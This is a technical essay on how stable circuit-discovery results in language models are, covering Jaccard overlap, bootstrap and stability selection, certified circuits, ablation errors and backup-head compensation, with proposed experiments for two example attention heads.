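Top-k selection keeps the k heads with the highest scores, so the size of the set is constant, but a head can drop out because another head's score rose. If the 20th and 21st heads have means of 0.045 and 0.043 logits, with independent standard errors of 0.02, they swap places in about 47% of resamples. Which of them is in the circuit then depends on a difference of 0.002 logits, or 0.05% of the gap.

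### The Jaccard index

The usual measure of agreement between two selected sets is the Jaccard index, the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union. If both sets have k heads and r of them differ, it is

J = (k − r) / (k + r)

For ten heads, one replacement gives 9/11 = 0.82 and two give 8/12 = 0.67.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers report a circuit as stable only if its mean pairwise Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. For a ten-head circuit, this threshold allows about one head to be swapped for another between a typical pair of resamples. Using more resamples makes the estimate of the mean index more precise, but doesn't make the circuit more stable.

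The same threshold is stricter for small sets of heads than for large ones. If two identical sets have fewer than ten heads, replacing one head in either set lowers their index to 0.8 or below. Two random sets of 130 heads out of 144 have an index of about 0.82, so a very large circuit can pass by chance. An analyst can check for this by calculating the index for random sets of the same size.

### How much circuits change in practice

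Méloux and colleagues reran the discovery procedure on 100 bootstrap resamples, on new datasets from the same generator, and on paraphrased prompts. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model. The table gives the mean Jaccard indices. The second row, calculated from their detailed results, includes only the five model-task combinations they tested in all three ways.

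| | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported combinations | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Five shared combinations | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object identification | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Only one of the eight bootstrap results is above 0.8. GPT-2 small scores 1.00 on subject-verb agreement, but its circuit for that task had only one edge under the standard settings, and comparing two one-edge circuits can only give a score of 0 or 1.

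Changing the method sometimes had a larger effect than changing the data. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from seven configurations with a median circuit. On the greater-than task, changing both the replacement activations and how scores were averaged gave an overlap with the median circuit of 0.086. On indirect object identification, using a different gradient estimate gave an overlap of 0.071.

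The sizes of these circuits explain part of the disagreement. In the greater-than comparison, circuits of 10 and 28 edges share three edges. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36. In the other comparison, circuits of nine and six edges share one edge. The nine-edge circuit disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, and the six-edge circuits did about as badly or worse. The low overlap is a good reason to distrust either circuit, but it is weak evidence of how much two accurate circuits would differ.

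### Whether the bootstrap overstates instability

Bootstrap resampling of 100 pairs doesn't exaggerate how much a mean varies, even though each resample contains only about 63 distinct pairs. Repeated pairs get more weight, and the means of two resamples differ by about as much as the means of two independent samples of 100.

Top-k selection is different because it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in score can bring an excluded head into the set. Resamples also vary around the sample means, which already contain sampling error. For two heads that are candidates for the last place in a set, the table shows how often two datasets would lead to different choices, assuming bell-shaped errors and averaging over many original samples.

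| True gap between the heads (standard errors) | Two new datasets | Two bootstrap resamples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 27% | 25% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 3% |

The bootstrap overstates the instability of two heads' ranking when the true gap between them is clear, because the original sample sometimes narrows the gap by chance and resampling then adds a second round of error. It understates instability when the heads are nearly tied, because the original sample puts one head ahead by luck and the resamples tend to repeat that order.

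One remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws fewer than n pairs for each resample. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) shows that, in large samples, this gives the right distribution of ranks when there are ties. It also works for gaps clearly larger or smaller than the sampling error, but gaps close in size to that error remain a problem. The analyst also has to choose m.

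Overstated instability could explain part of the difference between 0.56 and 0.79 in Méloux and colleagues' results, if most of the selected edges were well separated from the rest. But the circuits also differed in quality. For the base Llama model on indirect object identification, their outputs differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs and 15% in the runs with new datasets. Resampling alone seems unlikely to cause such a large difference, so the experiments may have differed in some other way, such as circuit size. A fair test would compare resamples with new datasets of the same size and select the same number of edges each time.

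### Stability selection

Averaging the Jaccard index over a whole set hides which heads are unstable. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, instead measure how often each item recurs. Applied to heads, the procedure is:

1. Draw half of the prompt pairs at random, without replacement.
2. Select the q heads with the highest mean shifts on that half.
3. Repeat many times, typically about 100, and record how often each head is among the q.
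4. Keep the heads whose selection frequency is at least π.

They tested the method on 4,088 genes measured in 115 bacterial samples, after shuffling all but six of the genes to remove any relation to the outcome. The lasso, a standard method, included 14 shuffled genes in its model when tuned by cross-validation. Selection frequencies clearly separated at least four of the six intact genes from the shuffled ones, and a randomised variant separated all six.

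The method also limits the expected number of falsely selected heads. For p heads in total,

expected false selections ≤ q² / [(2π − 1) × p]

With ten of 144 heads selected per half-sample and a 90% threshold, the limit is 100 / (0.8 × 144) = 0.87. The reasoning takes four steps:

1. Under the assumptions below, a head with no effect has at most a 10/144 = 0.069 chance of being in the top ten on one half of the data. The other half has no pairs in common with the first, so the chance of being in the top ten on both is at most 0.069² = 0.0048.
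2. A head that is in the top ten on at least 90% of halves must be there on both halves in at least 80% of the splits.
3. If the average frequency of double selection is 0.0048, the chance that it reaches 0.8 is at most 0.0048 / 0.8 = 0.006.
4. Multiplying by 144 heads gives 0.87.

A limit of 0.87 on the expected number of false heads is much weaker than a 5% family-wise error rate, because it still allows at least one false head in up to 87% of samples.

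The bound assumes that the pairs are independent, that selection does no worse than random guessing, and that the heads with no effect are exchangeable. Exchangeable here means that swapping any two of these heads would not change the selection probabilities. This is doubtful for attention heads because some have much more scatter than others. In the example with 20 selected heads, a head with a true mean of zero and three times B's standard deviation would be selected in about 30% of half-samples, versus 6% for a typical null head. Dividing each head's mean by its standard error would reduce this problem.

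Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, remove the exchangeability assumption by using both halves of each random split. Their bound holds for any number of splits, but it applies to selected heads with a low selection probability, not to selected heads with no effect. The noisy null head's selection probability could be too high for the bound to cover it. They also prove a tighter bound that holds when the frequency of double selection has a single-peaked distribution. With 50 splits, this would lower the limit from 0.87 to about 0.30.

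The choice of q matters particularly for small shifts. With q = 10, the 12 strong heads fill every place, so B cannot be selected. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) recommends making q large enough to include every real signal. With q = 20, the original bound rises to 3.5 false heads. B would then need a sample mean of about 0.07 logits to reach the 90% threshold, which happens in about 7% of samples, close to its 6% power under Bonferroni. The bound is also very loose in this example, where the expected number of false selections is about 0.03.

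### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use random deletion to find edges whose selection can withstand a limited number of changes to the prompt set. Their method works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt independently with probability d and run the algorithm on the remaining prompts. Repeat to get a first batch of circuits, and use it to guess whether each edge belongs in or out.
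2. Draw a second batch of 1,000 random deletions and count how often each guess holds.
3. For each edge, use a binomial test to check whether the guess would hold in more than a share τ of all random deletions, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.
4. Label the edge "in" or "out" if it passes, and abstain if it doesn't. The certified circuit consists of the "in" edges.

Abstaining is like an undecided result in an equivalence test. With 32,491 edges, τ = 0.9 and an overall failure probability of 0.001, an edge has to appear in about 95% of the second batch to be labeled "in".

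The guarantee covers up to r added, removed or replaced prompts, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log d, rounded down

The formula comes from a bound on how much r changed prompts can affect an edge's selection probability. The random deletions remove all r of them with probability d^r, leaving the algorithm's input the same as before, so the changes can alter the selection probability by at most 1 − d^r. If the probability started above τ, it stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − d^r) is at least 0.5. For indirect object identification, the researchers used d = 0.95 and τ = 0.90, which gives r = 9.

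Their theorem states that the label itself won't change, but the proof shows only that most random deletions will still favour the same decision. With nine changed prompts, an edge's selection probability could fall from 0.91 to 0.54. Most runs would still include the edge, but the method would abstain, so the certified circuit could change.

The large radii also depend on deleting nearly all the data. The GPT-2 small experiments used 100 prompts per task, so d = 0.95 leaves about five. On the greater-than task, d = 0.99 leaves one prompt on average, and about 37% of the samples are empty. If an empty sample counted as selecting no edges, no edge could appear in more than about 63% of runs, so none could pass at τ = 0.90. The implementation must therefore treat empty samples differently. If it redraws them, the samples no longer have the distribution the proof assumes.

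Small shifts are unlikely to meet the stability threshold at these deletion rates. On five pairs, head B's mean has a standard error of 0.089 logits and is positive only about 67% of the time, so the method would abstain even on its sign. Head A's mean would be positive more than 99.9% of the time.

The certified circuits were smaller than those from EAP-IG alone. On indirect object identification, they kept 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for EAP-IG, and both circuits gave the right answer on all the test prompts. Anani and colleagues chose the best of several settings of d and τ for each test, which favours their method. In an image model, repeating the procedure with new random deletions produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.973. But these runs used the same images, so the overlap measures simulation error, not how the circuit would change with new data. The certificate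 doesn't cover a completely new set of 100 prompts either, since that could require 100 replacements and the largest reported radius is 59.

### More stable scores

Reducing the error in the scores also makes selection more stable. Wu and colleagues compared their conductance score with EAP-IG. For each template, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit on each set and calculated the six pairwise Jaccard indices. They repeated this for a range of circuit sizes in four models, on three tasks.

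The comparisons that found equal or higher overlap for conductance circuits were each made within one template, so they don't show that a circuit found on one template would recur on another. Wu and colleagues also point out that a method could get a perfect index by choosing the same edges for every task. Conductance circuits reproduced the models' behaviour, so this can't explain their overlap, but they were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG circuits.

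### Stable artefacts and stable cores

A method that makes the same mistake on every sample gives stable results. For example, ranking heads by average absolute shift puts a head with B's scatter and a true mean of zero above C in almost every resample, because the head's scatter is about the same each time.

Stability selection can overstate a head's stability when the analyst resamples pairs rather than templates. For example, a head might add 0.80 logits on one of the ten templates and nothing on the others. If the analyst draws half of the pairs and selects 20 heads, this head is selected about 95% of the time, compared with 50% if the analyst draws half of the templates instead.

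High overlap may also have nothing to do with the task. Wu and colleagues found that in models trained to have few non-zero weights, circuits for different templates of the same task overlapped more as the weights became sparser. However, overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the models may have been reusing the same components for many purposes. Comparing overlap within a task with overlap between tasks helps to rule this out.

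A low Jaccard index can mislead in the opposite direction. In the example with 20 selected heads, the sets selected from two new datasets would have an average index of about 0.45, even though both include all 12 strong heads. Méloux and colleagues report an extreme real case for the base Llama model on indirect object identification, where one configuration found 448 edges and the median circuit had seven. The index between these two circuits was 0.016, which at those sizes means that the larger one contained all seven edges.

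They also produced 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, varying the data and several settings at once, and counted how often each edge appeared. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. They report that seven appeared in more than 80%, but their list of the most frequent edges has only four above that level, including the direct connection from head 9.9 to the logits, at 84%. The most frequent edges were fairly stable even though the full circuits varied widely.

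Méloux and colleagues suggest that an index that gives more weight to important edges might reveal such a core. If each of the 12 strong heads had a shift of 0.80 logits and each weak head about 0.04, weighting by shift would raise the index in the example from 0.45 to about 0.94. But the weighted index would hardly change if every weak head were replaced, so it can't be used to judge small shifts. For a head like B, the selection frequency is more informative, together with the sign and confidence interval of its shift.

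## When a reliable shift is evidence of a mechanism

Suppose head B's shift of 0.04 logits recurs on new prompts and templates and remains significant after correction for 144 tests. The conclusion that B helps to identify the indirect object still relies on four premises, and a significance test directly supports only one of them.

| Premise | Evidence for it | What a significance test adds |
|---|---|---|
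| The shift is reproducible | Confidence intervals, held-out prompts and templates | Direct support, if the analyst flips the right units |
| The intervention isolated the head | Checks on the code, realistic replacement values, exact patching | Nothing |
| The effect is specific to the task | Other tasks, irrelevant corruptions, matched controls | Support only if the null hypothesis is about one of these comparisons |
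| The head does what the explanation says | Predictions that other explanations don't make | Nothing until there is a prediction to test |

A p-value of 0.0001 instead of 0.01 strengthens the case that the shift is reproducible but adds no support for the other three premises. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly distinguishes estimation error, which standard statistics can deal with, from a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made about it.

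Huang ranks causal claims in five levels, from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (a probe can read the information), an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. The five heads that Huang selected in GPT-2 small beat the matched controls by a wide margin but reach only the third level, an intervention effect, because the evidence that their effect is specific to copying was weak.

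### Significant shifts that mislead

Huang also found a coding error that breaks the second premise. In GPT-2, each attention layer computes its heads' outputs separately, places them side by side and multiplies them by one output matrix, which mixes them. To remove a head, the code has to zero that head's slice before the mixing. The existing program that Huang was auditing zeroed a slice of the same size after the mixing. In GPT-2 small, this deletes 64 of the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream, and each of those numbers is a sum of contributions from all 12 heads.

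On the copying task, the scores from the misplaced hook (code that alters activations during a run) correlated at 0.057 with the scores from the correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001. The average disagreement per head in GPT-2 small was 0.067 nats. This is about a sixth of the selected heads' effect of 0.412, although Huang calls the two comparable. But it is more than twice the average effect of a random head, so the error would obscure most small shifts.

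No test on the resulting shifts would reveal the mistake, because the misplaced hook does the same damage every time. Its effects would recur on held-out prompts and could easily be significant. Huang's code checks the intervention directly, confirming that it zeroes the chosen head's slice and leaves the others unchanged.

An intervention can also hit the right head and still push it outside its normal range. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale:

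dose = 2 × (midpoint − new value) / (corrupted value − clean value)

Dose is measured from the midpoint between the clean and corrupted values, so leaving the clean value in place is a dose of +1 and patching in the corrupted value is a dose of −1. Suppose one number in a head's output is 5.0 on the clean prompt and 4.6 on the corrupted one. Replacing it with a dataset average of 4.5 is a dose of −1.5, and replacing it with zero is a dose of −24. Zeroing mostly removes the part of the output that is the same on both prompts, which carries no information about who received the drink. The resulting drop may be large and reproducible, but it mainly measures how much the model's performance degrades without its usual input.

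Activation patching from the paired prompt avoids this problem because its dose is always −1. Gradient estimates have a different weakness, which only patching can expose. If the gradient overstates a head's effect by 0.04 logits on every prompt, a head with no effect gets a shift of 0.04 and a tiny p-value.

General disruption undermines the third premise. In the copying study by Makou and colleagues, some heads attended mostly to the start-of-text marker and took no part in copying, but their connections contributed substantially to accuracy. Such heads can show reliable shifts on many tasks without doing anything specific to any one task.

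### Real roles behind small shifts

A head with a real role can also show only a small or non-significant shift, most often because other heads compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. Holding the backups at their usual outputs after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

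To find such backups, they measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model alone. The figure was only 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

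They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup head and an irrelevant head can have identical activations, gradients and individual effects in the intact model. Distinguishing the two would then require a second intervention, however many prompts were used.

The amount of compensation varies greatly between models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the effect of zeroing a set of heads into parts:

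fall in output = direct contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − normalisation change

"Suppression released" refers to copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. When that prediction weakens, they lower it less. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from this reduced suppression, 0.51 from other components, and 0.14 from the change in normalisation.

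They then compared six Pythia models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. In Pythia-12B, removing the heads lowered the output by about 0.38 logits. In Pythia-410M, it raised the output by about 0.05, so the model looked slightly better without heads that had been helping it. The same direct contribution can therefore produce effects that differ in size and sign between models. These figures are interpolated and concern groups of heads, so they can't be used to correct the shift of a single head like B.

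Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on when something breaks. They argue that the opposing response is always present and follows a straight line:

contribution = constant + slope × dose

A component with a negative slope, called a counterweight, contributes more as the signal it responds to weakens. On a true-or-false task in four larger models, 68 of 81 neurons and other directions followed this pattern, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed it, and all seven were counterweights.

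This account is easier to reconcile with the backup account than the wording suggests. A head with a constant of 0.30 and a slope of −0.23 contributes 0.07 logits in the clean model and 0.53 at a dose of −1. Its contribution is positive throughout, but in a single ablation it would look just like a backup head becoming active. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew gradually as they removed more name movers, which fits a linear response better than a sudden switch. However, the evidence for linearity comes mostly from a different task, and three of the ten heads in the indirect object circuit did not follow the rule.

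Saturated metrics also hide effects. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Small shifts are also hard to detect when accuracy is near its ceiling. In the earlier example where losing 0.08 logits changed 0.9% of answers, losing 0.04 would change about 0.4%, so a sample of 100 prompts would usually show no change.

Huang's alternative, log-probability, also becomes less sensitive near certainty. Lowering the correct answer's logit by 0.04 reduces its log-probability by about 0.022 if the model gives that answer a probability of 0.44, and by only 0.0004 if the probability is 0.99. The logit difference falls by 0.04 in both cases.

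Averaging can also hide a head's role. The effects of +0.40 and −0.32 nearly cancel for the head that has both, and C's response on a single template is lost when averaged with the other nine.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Makou and colleagues test most directly whether different circuits imply different mechanisms. Their 75 Pythia circuits differed between token-frequency bands, but a circuit found on one band usually worked on the others.

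To measure this, they started with the edges common to all five conditions (the four bands and the mixed control) and added edges from one condition's circuit. They compared the gain in accuracy on that condition with the average gain on the others. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 on that condition and by an average of 0.733 on the others, a ratio of 97%. The lowest ratio was 81%, in Pythia-70M. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03.

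The researchers most likely added all of a circuit's edges outside the common core, although the paper describes the added edges as those selected for only one condition. The gains match the whole gap between the core and the full circuit in all five models, and in a separate analysis, edges unique to one condition contribute almost nothing. If the test did add all the edges outside the core, it still shows that whole circuits transfer, but not that edges unique to one band are useful elsewhere.

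The researchers ran a positive control to check that the procedure could detect a real difference in mechanism. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads from the later layers damaged copying but not recall, and removing the MLPs did the reverse. The full procedure, run on these six models, gave a transfer ratio of −0.06 between the two rules, so edges added from one rule's circuit gave no benefit on the other rule.

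This is good evidence that the method can detect completely separate routes. It is weaker evidence that the method can detect partial specialisation, which a small shift would reflect, because the control has no intermediate cases.

Another of their tests is weaker evidence than it seems. They replaced the model's internal state at the last position with the state from a prompt in another band, and the four larger models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the swap worked best at the final layer, where the state already contains the answer, so it would succeed there no matter how the model had computed that answer.

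The study has other limits:

- ACDC either keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once. Two bands could use the same edge at different positions, and transfer would then look better than it should.
- Replacing activations with zeros removed the small advantage for a circuit's own band, but in the three largest models it also reduced the gains from adding edges to almost nothing, leaving little to compare.
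- All the models belong to one family. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the transfer ratios were 94% to 99%, but Pythia-410M kept a significant advantage of 0.019 for the circuit's own band.

### Three readings of instability

Researchers have given three explanations for why circuits change between datasets. Méloux and colleagues treat the change mainly as unreliable estimation, with too much variance in the scores. Wu and colleagues argue that the model uses different circuits for different templates. Makou and colleagues argue that several circuits are interchangeable and that small differences in the data decide which one the algorithm finds. The three readings make different predictions:

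| Test | Unreliable estimation | Different circuits for templates | Interchangeable circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add more pairs of the same kind | Selection settles | Selection settles separately for each template | Selection settles, but a slight change of wording can switch it |
| Run a circuit on another kind of prompt | Works once the scores are accurate | Fails | Works |
| Remove the components that differ between two circuits | Little effect | Damages only the matching prompts | Little effect one at a time, more when removed together |

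The results of Makou and colleagues are evidence that estimation error isn't the whole explanation. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges shared by all five conditions reach only about 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, even though each full circuit works well. If the edges that vary were pure noise, the shared edges would do as well without them. The circuits must therefore get the rest of their accuracy from partly different edges. Noise still seems a good explanation for the edges unique to one condition, because about 90% of them appeared in only one of three repeated extractions and they added almost no accuracy.

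The sharpest disagreement is about whether circuits transfer to new prompts. Wu and colleagues predict that a circuit will fail on a different template, but their example of the wrong verb form is a single pair of prompts. Makou and colleagues found broad transfer, but between sets of words rather than templates, so neither group tested the other's claim.

The obvious experiment is to extract a circuit from each of the two template groups that Wu and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, then measure transfer between them. A transfer ratio near 0.9 would suggest that the circuits are interchangeable, and a ratio near zero would suggest that they are separate.

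Until someone runs it, it is best to treat the readings as explanations for different components. B's small shift may be an estimation error, or B may be part of a redundant set, while C's pattern suggests a response to a particular kind of sentence. More data would help only with estimation error. *Dead Salmons* argues that researchers need more targeted interventions when several mechanisms can each produce the same behaviour on their own.

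### Experiments that could settle B and C

The best first step with C is to test it on new templates. Estimating C's average over all sentences would take about 180 templates, but testing a specific hypothesis takes far fewer. Suppose the responsive template is the only one in which a clause separates the two names. The analyst writes five new templates with such a clause and five without, and predicts a shift of about 0.40 logits on the first five and none on the others. If all five with the clause have larger shifts than all five without it, the p-value is 1/252, or 0.004, because there are 252 ways to choose five templates from ten. If none of the ten shows a shift, C's effect is probably specific to the original frame or to some feature the analyst hasn't identified.

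For B, the analyst can spread at least 200 new pairs over new templates, which gives 80% power for a single test if the true mean is 0.04. The analyst should also patch B in both directions and measure its effect with suspected partners removed:

growth = (effect of patching B and its partners together − effect of patching the partners alone) − effect of patching B alone

Suppose patching the partners alone lowers the logit difference by 0.50 and patching them together with B lowers it by 0.70. B's effect is then 0.20 instead of 0.04, an increase of 0.16. The analyst can calculate this increase for each pair and apply the sign-flip test. The partners should be identified from earlier work or on separate prompts. Other sets of heads that lower the logit difference by a similar amount when patched can serve as controls.

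| Result for B on new pairs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Mean near zero, with a narrow interval | The original shift came from the sample |
| About 0.04 in both directions, with no growth | A small effect with no sign of compensation |
| 0.04 when noising, 0.30 when denoising | Other heads can do B's job |
| 0.04 alone, 0.20 with partners removed | Compensation hid most of B's contribution |

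Growth shows that B matters when its partners are missing, but B may not do much in the intact model. An analyst could reasonably leave such a head out when explaining normal behaviour, but has to include it when predicting what an ablation will do.

None of these results would show what B or C computes. To find out, the analyst needs to test a prediction about attention. If B is a weak name mover, at the last position it should attend more to "Mary" than to "John" on the clean prompt, and the reverse on the corrupted one. Its shift should be larger on pairs where this preference is stronger, and blocking its attention to the two names should remove the shift. The blocking test matters most, because a head can attend to a word without using it. Huang cites earlier work in which attention weights often had little to do with how important the input was.

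A different explanation would predict a different pattern. If B is a copy-suppression head whose effect depends on the name movers, patching them should weaken its preference for one name. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind, in which replacing the retrieval heads' signal in the input to copy-suppression heads made those heads attend about equally to both names. For C, the predicted attention pattern should appear on new templates with the clause between the names but not on those without it.
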